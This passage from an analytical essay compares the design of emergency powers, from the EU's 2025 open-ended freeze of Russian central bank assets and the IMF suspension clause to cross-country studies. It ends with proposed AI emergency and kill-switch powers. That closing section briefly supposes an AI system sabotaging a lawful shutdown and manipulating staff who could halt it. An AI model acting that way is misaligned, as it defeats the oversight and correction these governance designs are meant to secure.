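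The regulation's preamble sets out the economic case. The war had already slowed growth, which was 1.9 percentage points below the Commission's forecast in the median member state in 2022–2023. Russia's public finances were under strain, so it would probably spend any money it recovered on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights over EU territory. Those attacks would do further economic damage. A longer war would also raise the cost of supporting Ukraine, hosting refugees and rearming.

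Only nine days passed between the Commission's proposal and the vote. Kreilinger found that Finland's parliament had formally backed its government's position and Denmark's had begun to examine the proposal, but no other national parliament reported examining it.

### How Hungary and Slovakia voted

Accounts differ on how firmly Slovakia and Hungary, the two main opponents, resisted the regulation. Leichsenring and Popp write that it passed even though both countries voted against it. Gros (2025), in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, writes that Hungary and its partners "chose not to object" to a measure they could have blocked.

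Hungary's public statements fit the first account better. Viktor Orbán called the step unlawful on the day of the vote, and his government reserved the right to challenge it in court. Hungary and Slovakia could not have stopped the regulation by voting no, because blocking a qualified majority takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and the two together have a little over 3%.

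Gros may still be right about the procedure. The Council voted in writing, which Kreilinger says requires every member state's agreement. If that rule applied here, Hungary and Slovakia allowed the written vote and then voted against the regulation. Refusing would probably have delayed the vote by only a few days, since ministers could have met and voted in person.

### The reversed default

The regulation mainly changed who could release the assets, which had already been frozen for nearly four years.

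| | Under the sanctions | Under Regulation 2025/2600 |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the freeze | All 27 states must agree every six months | No vote needed |
| To end the freeze | One state refuses to renew it | The Commission proposes ending it and a qualified majority agrees |
| If nobody acts | The freeze expires | The freeze continues |

Hungary could have ended the freeze alone under the old rule, but under the new one 14 states could want to end it and fail. Even 23 states could fail if the other four were, for example, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Estonia. The Commission can also keep the freeze in place by itself, because the Council can ask it to propose ending the freeze but cannot force it to do so. An American president has much the same power to keep an emergency in place under the National Emergencies Act.

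The Council calls the ban temporary, but the regulation has no end date. It sets three conditions that must all be met before the ban is lifted. Russia must end the war and pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and its actions must "objectively" have stopped posing a serious risk to the EU's economy. A peace treaty alone would not release the money. Even if Russia met all three, it would be up to the Commission and the Council to wind the ban down.

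The Commission must review the regulation every year to assess whether giving Russia the money would still threaten the EU's economy. Its first report to the Council is due by 31 December 2026. The review does not lead to a vote, and the ban stays in force if the Commission finds that the danger continues.

### Earlier measures had end dates

Governments had rarely used Article 122 before the war in Ukraine. Kreilinger counts five regulations based on it between 2010 and 2022: one during the euro crisis, one during the migration crisis and three during the pandemic. The Council then adopted six in 2022 and 2023, five of them on energy, and two more in 2025.

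Leichsenring notes that the energy measures of 2022 all had time limits, unlike the asset freeze. A cap on gas prices applied for one year from February 2023. The Council extended it once, and it lapsed at the end of January 2025. In August 2022 the Council adopted a one-year scheme to cut gas use, which it also extended once. When that extension ended in March 2024, the Council only recommended that countries keep saving gas. Each extension required a new proposal and a new qualified majority, so the measures lapsed by default.

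The Council could have got round Hungary's veto and still kept an end date. If the ban had expired every year unless a qualified majority renewed it, no single state could have released the money, but four states with more than 35% of the EU's population could have. The argument for having no end date is that Ukraine's lenders needed to be sure the assets would stay frozen for as long as the loan lasted. That concern is reasonable, but it comes from the plan to use the assets, which is not the reason the regulation gives for the ban.

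### Was it lawful?

Leichsenring and Popp think the Council broke the treaties. An EU law must rest on the treaty article that fits its main purpose, and Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union stops the institutions from using other powers to encroach on foreign policy. Leichsenring and Popp give three reasons for thinking that the main purpose here was foreign policy:

1. Freezing a state's assets is a standard sanction. The Council had never before adopted one under Article 122.
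2. The wording of the ban is almost identical to that of the existing sanction, and they see no reason why the same act should punish Russia in one law and protect the European economy in another.
3. The Commission proposed the ban as part of a package for lending to Ukraine, and based the rest of the package on the EU's powers over external relations.

They also argue that Article 122 is an exceptional power and should not be used when the treaties provide a more specific one. They sympathise with the governments that wanted to help Ukraine and accept that those governments had no realistic alternative.

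The European Commission argued in its proposal that the sanctions serve foreign policy, while the ban protects the EU's economic stability. Bruno Striebel, replying to Leichsenring and Popp, adds that Article 40 is ambiguously worded and that the EU's Court of Justice has sometimes let lawmakers pursue foreign policy aims under other articles. Leichsenring accepts this, and also that the Court has not ruled directly on how Article 40 limits Article 122, but he insists that a measure's main purpose determines which article applies.

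The Commission's economic argument has some merit, since handing €210 billion to a hostile neighbour at war would probably have been costly for Europe. But almost anything a hostile power does has some effect on the economy, so a qualified majority could use the same argument to avoid a veto on many other foreign policy decisions.

### A precedent that four states tried to prevent

Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta worried about this too. They voted for the regulation but reportedly added a statement to the Council's minutes saying that it should set no precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy and that its consequences might reach well beyond this case. Belgium also feared Russian retaliation if the EU used the assets, and the other members could now outvote it.

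Such a statement does not bind the Council. Only three days later, on 15 December, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters that Article 122 would also allow a qualified majority to use the frozen assets for Ukraine. He said that the other options needed unanimity and that the EU could not reach it.

When the leaders met on 18 December, they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow on the markets, instead of following his suggestion. This required a unanimous change to the EU budget, which Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic accepted in return for an exemption from the costs. Dimitri Spieker, an EU lawyer quoted by the Max Planck Society, says Belgium had no real veto over the use of the assets. He sees the leaders' decision to listen to Belgium anyway as a sign of solidarity, and doubts that outvoting the country most at risk would have been compatible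 with the duty of solidarity in the treaties.

Belgium's protection was therefore political, and it may not last. The leaders reserved the right to use the assets to repay the loan. In late August 2026 the foreign ministers of Poland, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the EU to consider again whether to use them, according to RMF24's *Na tę decyzję czekała Moskwa. Klęska Węgier* (2026).

The veto still works wherever no other treaty article offers a plausible way round it. Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* (2026) reports that a fund that repays member states for arms sent to Ukraine was still blocked in September 2026, months after Orbán had left office. Gros's view that December 2025 may have been the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy therefore looks premature.

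Kreilinger feared that Hungary would retaliate by vetoing everything it could, but Orbán lost power within five months, so he had little time to do so. Outvoted states may also refuse to carry out a decision. In 2015 the Council used a different emergency article to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, outvoting Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2017, but Hungary never took in anyone under the scheme. The scheme needed the cooperation of the states that had lost the vote, whereas the asset freeze mainly needs that of Belgium, which voted for it.

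### The courts in 2026

Three lawsuits bear on how far governments can go to avoid a veto or a parliament. The oldest concerns Security Action for Europe (SAFE), the other regulation that the Council based on Article 122 in 2025. It offers member states up to €150 billion in loans to buy weapons. Parliament's legal affairs committee decided unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. In August 2025 Parliament sued to annul the regulation. It supports the loans themselves, and the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* says that Parliament asked for them to continue while the case is pending.

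Parliament has a good argument about urgency. Famà's *More Debt or Less Security?* points out that earlier loan schemes under Article 122 responded to an existing economic crisis, whereas SAFE is meant to prepare Europe's defences by 2030. In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze places SAFE between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy, for which the treaties have a separate article. Another Verfassungsblog article (2025) argues that a trend of using emergency powers that leave Parliament out began with the pandemic and grew during the energy crisis. Emergency powers can become normal even if no emergency law is made permanent, because the Council can keep using Article 122 for new purposes.

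*EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government*, from the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, describes the second case, which Hungary brought over a different way of getting round its veto. In May 2024 the Council decided to spend the profits from the frozen assets on military aid for Ukraine. Hungary let the rules for distributing the money pass by abstaining. A month later the committee in charge of the fund ruled that this abstention barred Hungary from voting on the first payment. Hungary argued that the committee had taken away its vote without legal grounds. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed the case without considering whether excluding Hungary was lawful, because it has no jurisdiction over political and strategic choices in foreign policy.

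Of the three cases, only the Russian central bank's directly concerns the December regulation. The bank sued on 27 February 2026, claiming violations of its property rights, its sovereign immunity and its right to a court hearing (Kyiv Independent, *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, 2026). It also argues that the Council needed unanimity. By October the court had allowed 12 member states to join the case on the Council's side (РАПСИ, *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). None of the four states that signed the statement about precedent is among them, not even Belgium, where most of the money is held.

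The Hungarian ruling does not help the Council much in this case, because judges generally stay out of foreign policy but review economic laws. The Council avoided the veto by calling the ban economic, but this also allows the courts to review whether it is. Leichsenring and Popp think that Russia is very unlikely to win and that a challenge from an outvoted member state would be more dangerous. Kreilinger expects the court would probably keep the ban in effect even if it annulled the regulation.

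### Uniting for Peace

The United Nations (UN) found a weaker way round a veto in 1950. Each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can block a decision. In June and July, the Council could organise the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and resumed using his veto. In November the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted an American plan called "Uniting for Peace".

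Under this resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to peace when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. Any nine of the Council's 15 members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session, which must meet within 24 hours. No permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly can then, by a two-thirds majority, recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. States don't have to follow these recommendations.

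In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt together with Israel and vetoed Security Council resolutions on the attack. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and Britain and France withdrew within weeks. During the same weeks the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, and it refused. The main difference was American pressure. The United States withheld financial support from Britain while the pound was falling, but it was not willing to risk a war over Hungary. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not comply.

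Uniting for Peace is hard to abuse because it gives the majority little power. It lets most of the world's governments take a joint position quickly when the Security Council cannot, and it can lend legitimacy to states that are already willing to act. It could not have kept €210 billion frozen against the wishes of the government that controlled the money.

### The IMF's suspension clause

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has a clause that does bind its members. Article XXVII of its founding treaty lets the Executive Board suspend some of the Fund's rules if an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten its activities. A suspension needs 85% of the total voting power, and each country's share depends mainly on its financial contribution. Members that together hold more than 15% can therefore block a suspension, and the United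 States, with about 16.5%, can do so alone.

The treaty lists the rules that the Board may suspend. Most of them concern the conditions for borrowing, repayment and charges. The voting rules are not on the list, so a majority cannot use an emergency to give itself more control over the Fund.

A suspension lasts for up to a year. The Board of Governors, on which every member country has a seat, can extend it by up to two more years if it finds that the emergency continues. This again requires 85% of the votes. The Executive Board can end a suspension at any time by a simple majority. The United States can therefore block a suspension or its extension, but it cannot keep one going against a majority of the voting power.

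The IMF clause is almost the opposite of the EU's asset freeze, which has no end date and is as hard to end as it was to begin. Like Germany's rules on the state of defence, the clause makes an emergency easier to end than to start. However, the Fund appears never to have used it, even in 2008 or 2020, when it lent heavily under its ordinary rules. This may mean that those rules were flexible enough, or that the 85% threshold is too high for the clause to be useful in a crisis.

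### When international bodies keep their emergency powers

*Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), by the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, compares six cases in which the UN Security Council, the EU or the World Health Organization (WHO) took on exceptional powers. In some cases the powers became a normal part of the organisation's authority, which he calls a ratchet. In others, opposition forced the organisation to give them up or accept limits on them, which he calls a rollback.

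During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO warned travellers away from affected areas and publicly criticised China for withholding information, although its members had never clearly given it the power to do either. The outbreak ended within months, and most governments thought the WHO had done well. In 2005 they wrote much of what it had done into new International Health Regulations.

In 2009 the WHO used its new powers to declare an emergency over swine flu. The disease was milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. It had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and some experts behind its earlier guidance had ties to drug companies. The WHO later revised its pandemic guidance and became more open about who advised it.

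Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an organisation keeps its powers if it can convince others in public debate that they were proportionate, meaning necessary and no greater than the danger required. It loses them if its critics make the better argument. He found that this explanation fitted the six cases better than two others he tested, the design of the institution and the balance of power among its member states.

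Six cases are a small basis for a general theory, and it is hard to measure how persuasive an argument was without looking at who won. Swine flu's mildness may have mattered more than the critics' arguments. These organisations were mostly stretching their mandates rather than using a clause written for emergencies, so the finding does not show that the wording of such a clause is unimportant.

The Security Council's terrorist blacklist shows how a successful challenge can change the rules. After the September 2001 attacks, the Council greatly expanded the list, and every country had to freeze the assets of the people on it. A name came off only if every member of the committee in charge agreed, so one government could keep someone listed indefinitely. Those listed had no independent body to appeal to. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European law that froze the assets of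 one listed man, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, because he had never had a chance to defend himself.

The Security Council responded by appointing an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. A single member government can no longer prolong a freeze just by withholding its consent. In 2025 the EU made the opposite change to its freeze on Russia's assets, which now continues by default.

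Kreuder-Sonnen has also argued that the EU should write an emergency constitution, with conditions and limits agreed in advance. Kreilinger raises the same possibility at the end of his analysis of Article 122. Such a constitution would require a treaty change, which all 27 states would have to ratify, including those outvoted in December 2025.

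## What the cases share, and what data from many countries add

Nine sets of emergency powers that governments have used compare as follows on the six questions.

| Case | Who declares | Who holds | What it covers | How long | If nobody votes | Who can end it | What held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, to 202 BC | A consul, on the Senate's advice | The dictator he names | One task | Until the task is done, or six months | Lapses | The dictator, by resigning | Held for about three centuries |
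| Weimar Article 48 | President | President | Almost any "measure" | No limit | Continues | President or Reichstag | Failed: the president could dissolve the Reichstag |
| Lincoln, 1861 | President | President | Troops, blockade, spending, arrests | No limit | Continues | Congress, once he had summoned it | Mixed: Congress ratified the military measures, but arrests continued without its approval |
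| US National Emergencies Act | President | President | Powers in the statutes he names | One year, renewable without limit | Continues if the president signs a notice | President, or Congress with two-thirds against a veto | Failed: the oldest emergency dates from 1979 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Congress, by statute | FBI and intelligence agencies | Surveillance | Four years at first, for 16 provisions | Lapses | Congress | Mostly failed: 14 provisions became permanent |
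| France, 2015–2017 | Government | Interior minister and prefects | Searches, house arrest, bans on gatherings | 12 days, then a period set by statute | Lapses | Parliament, by refusing an extension | Mixed: it ended, but ordinary law absorbed some of the powers |
| Hungary, 2020–2026 | Government | Government | Decrees that override statutes | 15 days per decree; from late 2022, 30 days per emergency | Lapses | Government, or parliament by refusing an extension | Failed: one alliance held two-thirds of the seats |
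| South Korea, 2024 | President | President and army | Arrests, speech, the press, meetings | No limit | Continues | A majority of all legislators | Held, narrowly |
| EU asset freeze, 2025 | Nobody; the Council acts on a Commission proposal | Council and Commission | The Russian central bank's assets | No end date | Continues | A qualified majority, if the Commission proposes it | The freeze has held; a lawsuit is pending |

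Germany's state of defence, section 37 of South Africa's constitution and the IMF's suspension clause are not among the cases because nobody appears to have used them. They have some of the tightest limits of any emergency clause, so there is no evidence of how the designs that look safest on paper work in a crisis.

### Patterns and exceptions

Who can end an emergency seems to explain more of the outcomes than any other factor. In Weimar Germany, Hungary and the United States, whoever used the powers could also overcome the body that was supposed to end them. Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag, Orbán led the majority in parliament, and an American president can veto a resolution ending his emergency. South Korea's president had no such hold over the Assembly, and his martial law lasted about six hours. France is an exception, because its parliament could refuse any extension but approved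 all six. Even the Senate, where Hollande's opponents had a majority, voted for every one he asked for. A body that is free to refuse an extension may still approve it out of fear or because it agrees with the government.

A power that lapses unless somebody renews it should also be easier to end than one that continues until somebody stops it. The EU's cap on gas prices and the American surveillance power in Section 702 both lapsed when they weren't renewed. But Hungary's emergency lasted for years even though it needed renewal, because Orbán's side always had the votes to renew it. South Korea's would have continued by default, but it was voted down because Yoon's side never had enough votes to keep it in place.

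In Rome, the official who declared an emergency could not also hold the emergency powers, since a consul could not appoint himself dictator. German and American presidents could do both, and they often prolonged their own emergencies. The PATRIOT Act shows that separating the two roles is not enough to keep emergency powers temporary. Congress created surveillance powers for others to use and still made most of them permanent, probably because its members feared being blamed if an attack came after the powers expired.

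When a check could end an emergency, the holder of the emergency powers or his allies often try to disable it. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, Yoon sent soldiers to the National Assembly, and in 2025 the US House majority passed a rule that stopped counting days toward the deadline for a vote on ending an emergency. General von Seeckt, however, gave his powers back in 1924 even though he had the army's support.

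Emergency measures also tend to survive in ordinary law, as they did in France in 2017. *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* points out that Hungary's ban on "scaremongering" stayed in the criminal code after the first Covid emergency ended in June 2020. But the EU did not make its gas price cap permanent, perhaps because prices had fallen and few governments still wanted it.

### Why famous cases mislead

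Nine cases cannot show how often emergency powers do harm, and these nine probably make harm look more common than it is. Historians study Weimar because the republic collapsed, while hardly anyone writes about a government that declared an emergency after a flood and ended it a month later.

A comparison of several countries can have the same bias. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had all been democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. It can show how leaders use an emergency. Turkey's government, for example, purged the courts and the civil service during the emergency of 2016 to 2018, and moved the country to a presidential system while political activity was restricted. But because the study covers only countries that declined, it cannot show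 how many other leaders declared emergencies without doing lasting damage. The institute says that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

Counting every emergency avoids this problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on the subject, report that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, compiled 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the constitution's rules for declaring it, exceeded its constitutional powers, or kept it going longer than the constitution allowed.

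The other 738 are the closest we have to a count of emergencies that ended on time, but some of them had no time limit. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that in 2017 only 36% of constitutions set a fixed period for emergencies and made any extension depend on the legislature, up from just under 19% in 1979. An emergency can also lawfully last for years if parliament keeps extending it, as Hungary's did.

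In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how long countries took after about 850 emergencies to regain their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. A "fair share" of countries recovered very quickly, while some took a long time and may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. "Fair share" is vague, but the result suggests that Weimar is a poor guide to what usually happens.

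*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), the later version of the study, reports that autocracies broke their constitutions during emergencies more often than democracies did, and that governments did so more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In a smaller group of 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more constitutional violations in countries in recession and in those whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency.

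They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, which is odd if approval is supposed to restrain governments. This may only be because a longer procedure has more steps to get wrong, or because governments that expect a refusal skip the vote. Either way, the share of unlawful emergencies is a poor measure of how much harm a clause does, because strict rules are easier to break than minimal ones.

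### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the political damage. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, it found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a 4% chance of decline in an ordinary year, for example, would become 7% under an emergency.

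Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes the study's method. The study took its measure of democracy from V-Dem, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries, and found 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. It combined these data with two sources on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

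The main difficulty is that a crisis can cause both a declared emergency and democratic decline. A failed coup may lead a president to declare an emergency and to arrest his opponents, and he might have arrested them even without the declaration. A leader who already plans to stay in power has a further reason to declare an emergency. In both situations, emergencies and democratic decline would appear together even if the emergency clause did no harm.

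Adjusting for wealth and inequality helps with part of this, but countries that are similar in those respects may still have leaders with different intentions, which nobody can measure directly. Emergencies also usually restrict civil liberties, so experts rating a country may mark it down for the emergency itself rather than for any lasting change.

Lührmann and Rooney do not claim to have settled the question. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first edition of their paper, compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. It put the increase at 59%, using the same number of democracies and the same years as the later edition. The change to 75% suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the researchers analyse the data, though both editions find an effect.

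Comparing different kinds of emergency helps show what causes democratic decline. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made domestic events were. If the emergency clause alone were responsible, some decline should also follow emergencies declared over natural disasters. The difference therefore points to the political crisis, or the leader's reasons for declaring an emergency.

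This does not rule out the clause as part of the cause, since a power to ban meetings is more useful against protesters than against a flood. Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government, and found that the design of the emergency provisions mattered. South Korea in 2024 fits this pattern, though the court ruled only after the Assembly had ended martial law.

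Another study, *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict*, uses statistics to try to isolate the effect of the constitution. It starts from the idea that a leader who gains power in an emergency has a reason to seek a conflict. South Korean prosecutors accuse Yoon of doing roughly this with his drone flights. The study finds that democracies with stronger emergency powers are more likely to enter international conflicts.

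To separate cause from correlation, it uses an "instrumental variable", which affects the suspected cause and can influence the outcome only through that cause. The instrument here is how specific a country's constitution is. A specific constitution may contain more about emergencies, and it seems to have little to do with whether a country goes to war. The method works only if that second assumption is true. It could fail if, for example, specific constitutions tend to be newer and newer democracies have more disputes with their neighbours for other reasons.

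### What natural disasters can test

Bjørnskov and Voigt take a different approach to cause and effect by treating natural disasters as outside shocks. A government cannot cause an earthquake to gain powers, whereas terrorism and domestic unrest depend partly on what it does. They ask whether countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power have fewer deaths in disasters, as the usual argument for such powers implies.

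Their measure is the Indicator of Emergency Powers, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two halves. One half, which the economists call the cost side, covers how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it, and on what grounds. The benefit side covers what the government gains, namely whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, censor the media and take property. The study estimated roughly this equation:

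log(deaths) = a + b × log(people affected) + c × (emergency powers) + other factors

The number of people affected is a proxy for the size of the disaster. The key figure is *c*, which shows whether more or fewer people die in disasters of the same size when a constitution grants more power. The data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and include only years with a disaster that affected at least one person in a thousand. The analysis adjusts for income, population, type of government, region, legal tradition and the previous year's deaths.

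More people died in disasters where the executive had more to gain from declaring an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference in the main results. In serious disasters, governments with more to gain also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments use disasters for their own political purposes instead of concentrating on relief.

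One result from the same study makes this explanation less convincing. If emergency powers distracted governments from saving lives, the harm should be greatest when those powers are in use, but the pattern was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. This estimate was imprecise, so a real difference may have gone undetected. But countries with permissive constitutions may also handle disasters badly for some other reason, such as a weak civil service.

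Randomness in the disasters does not solve this, because nobody assigned the constitutions at random. The study found almost no relationship between a country's exposure to disasters and how permissive its clause was. However, separate work by the same researchers on the origins of emergency clauses finds that disaster-prone countries give the executive *less* power. A country used to earthquakes might have both a cautious constitution and good building codes, and the codes, rather than the constitution, could be keeping people alive. Adjusting for the previous year's deaths captures some of this experience, but probably not all.

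The index is also of limited use as a guide to drafting because none of its six components measures how long an emergency lasts, what happens if nobody votes, or who can end the emergency. Studies that rely on it therefore provide almost no evidence about sunset clauses or a rule like South Korea's.

It also measures only the text. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, although they use their powers very differently. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, among the higher scores for recent constitutions, but *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* places it in the "strong legislature" group with West Germany and South Africa. Hungary's parliament did have strong formal rights, but Orbán's side controlled it, which an index of constitutional wording cannot measure.

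### Why some constitutions allow more

*The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2015), the early draft of the work on origins, considers three reasons for writing emergency powers into a constitution. The drafters may want to save lives in a disaster, or they may want more power for themselves. The clause may also be part of a bargain, in which a ruling elite accepts a stronger parliament or a wider right to vote because it keeps a way to override them in a crisis.

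The draft found that emergency powers were stronger in countries where more institutions could veto the government in normal times, in richer countries, and in countries that had recently had a coup. The authors thought this fitted the second and third motives better than the first. The bargain explains the link with vetoes especially naturally, since a government that many bodies can block has more reason to demand a way round them. But this link does not show that either side intended a bargain, and countries with more vetoes may differ in ways the study did not measure.

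The published version, also called *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), still reports the links with vetoes, income and recent coups. It also reports that constitutional assemblies dominated by legislators are reluctant to give the executive much extra power, as one would expect of people who will sit in the legislature afterwards.

Countries choose their own clauses, so a study can easily mistake the effect of a country's history for the effect of its constitution. Two earlier studies of repression show this risk. In 1996 Davenport found that governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions were less willing to repress people. In 2004 Keith and Poe found more human rights abuses where those provisions limited the executive more tightly. The second result need not mean that limits cause abuse, because people who have lived under a violent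 government have more reason to write limits into their next constitution, and the violence may continue despite them.

The wording does seem to have some effect on what governments do. The earlier *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) suggests that even military governments that took power in a coup respond to constitutional limits when deciding whether to declare an emergency. This finding covers only declarations, however, and a government that follows the rules for declaring an emergency may still abuse the powers it gains.

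### The pandemic

Covid-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare governments, because nearly all of them faced the same kind of crisis within a few months. At the start of May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

*This time is different?*, a study of the first wave, found that the severity of a country's epidemic made no difference to whether its government declared an emergency. The most important factor was how much power the government stood to gain. This suggests that governments weren't responding to need, but case numbers are an imperfect measure of need. A government may act early to avoid a bad outbreak. The finding still adds to the difficulty with Lührmann and Rooney's estimate. If governments with the most to gain are the most likely to declare emergencies, comparing countries with and without emergencies also means comparing governments with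 different incentives.

The pandemic also reversed an earlier finding that unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that in 2020 and 2021 such emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. A stronger rule of law was also associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

This is probably because countries that take their constitutions seriously tend to have detailed rules, along with courts and journalists who notice when a government breaks them. In July 2021, for example, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown and should have chosen one that needed parliament's permission in advance. A government can break an emergency rule without dismantling democracy, as Spain's did. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on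 the pandemic, describes mixed evidence on whether the pandemic made democratic decline worse, and cites one study in which countries with a stronger rule of law and better elections had a lower risk of decline.

The 2026 paper also found that governments with more permissive emergency clauses had a higher risk of acting unlawfully during the pandemic. Machiavelli's case for a lawful emergency office implies the opposite, since these governments should have had less need to break the law. The result is still a correlation, and governments that obtained generous clauses may already have been less inclined to accept limits. But it gives no support to the idea that a government will keep to the rules if the rules give it enough freedom to act.

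## What a fast-track clause for a joint AGI project could take from the cases

Nobody has yet tried an emergency clause in a joint AGI project, but several people have proposed emergency powers over AI, and the six questions apply to their proposals as well as to constitutions. Most of the proposals are for powers to slow or shut down an AI system. A joint project that feared a rival would want a power to speed up, which is harder to make safe because people can usually restart a system they were wrong to stop but may be unable to undo a deployment.

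### Emergency powers that people have proposed for AI

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a United Nations body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. In a crisis, its Executive Council could order a dangerous system shut down or restrict access to computing power worldwide. The chair and at least two deputies could act together, and the full council would review their decision within 48 hours. Alternatively, two-thirds of the available council members could act, with a review within seven days.

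Christoph sets no end date for these measures and does not explain what happens if the review ends in deadlock. If lifting a measure took the same two-thirds majority as adopting it, just over a third of the council could keep a worldwide restriction in place indefinitely. Counting only "available" members is also risky. If only six members of a 15-member council could be reached, four could act for the whole council, so anyone who wanted a measure adopted would have a reason to make opponents hard to reach.

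A bill in the US Congress also lacks an end date. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system, but only after determining that an incident has occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

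The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary has not answered after five days, the request fails and the order stands. Congress receives a report but does not vote on the order. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, which is a real check. Even so, the same official declares the emergency, gives the order and hears the first appeal.

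A power that only stops things can still lead to capture. If one member of a joint project could shut down everyone else's systems and leave its own running, it would gain about as much as it would from a power to deploy.

In October 2026, the Cato Institute proposed tighter rules for American state governors, many of whom can declare emergencies under broadly worded disaster laws. To declare one, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. These limits do well on most of the six questions, but a ratifying vote is a weak check when the executive's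 party controls the legislature, as Hungary shows.

Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026 and demanded immediate action from Congress, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. The speech invoked no legal powers, as the Cato Institute noted in a reply, which also warned that false alarms now could weaken the response to a real emergency later. In September Sanders had called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports.

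Sanders sees an emergency in AI moving too fast, while a government that fears a rival sees one in its own project moving too slowly. The same news could support both claims. A clause that referred only to "an emergency" would let whoever declares the emergency choose which one to act on.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The instruction would go through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and an expert board would have the final say. She suggests requiring a supermajority of the board for decisions that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause. Under that rule, a divided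 board would leave the pause in place.

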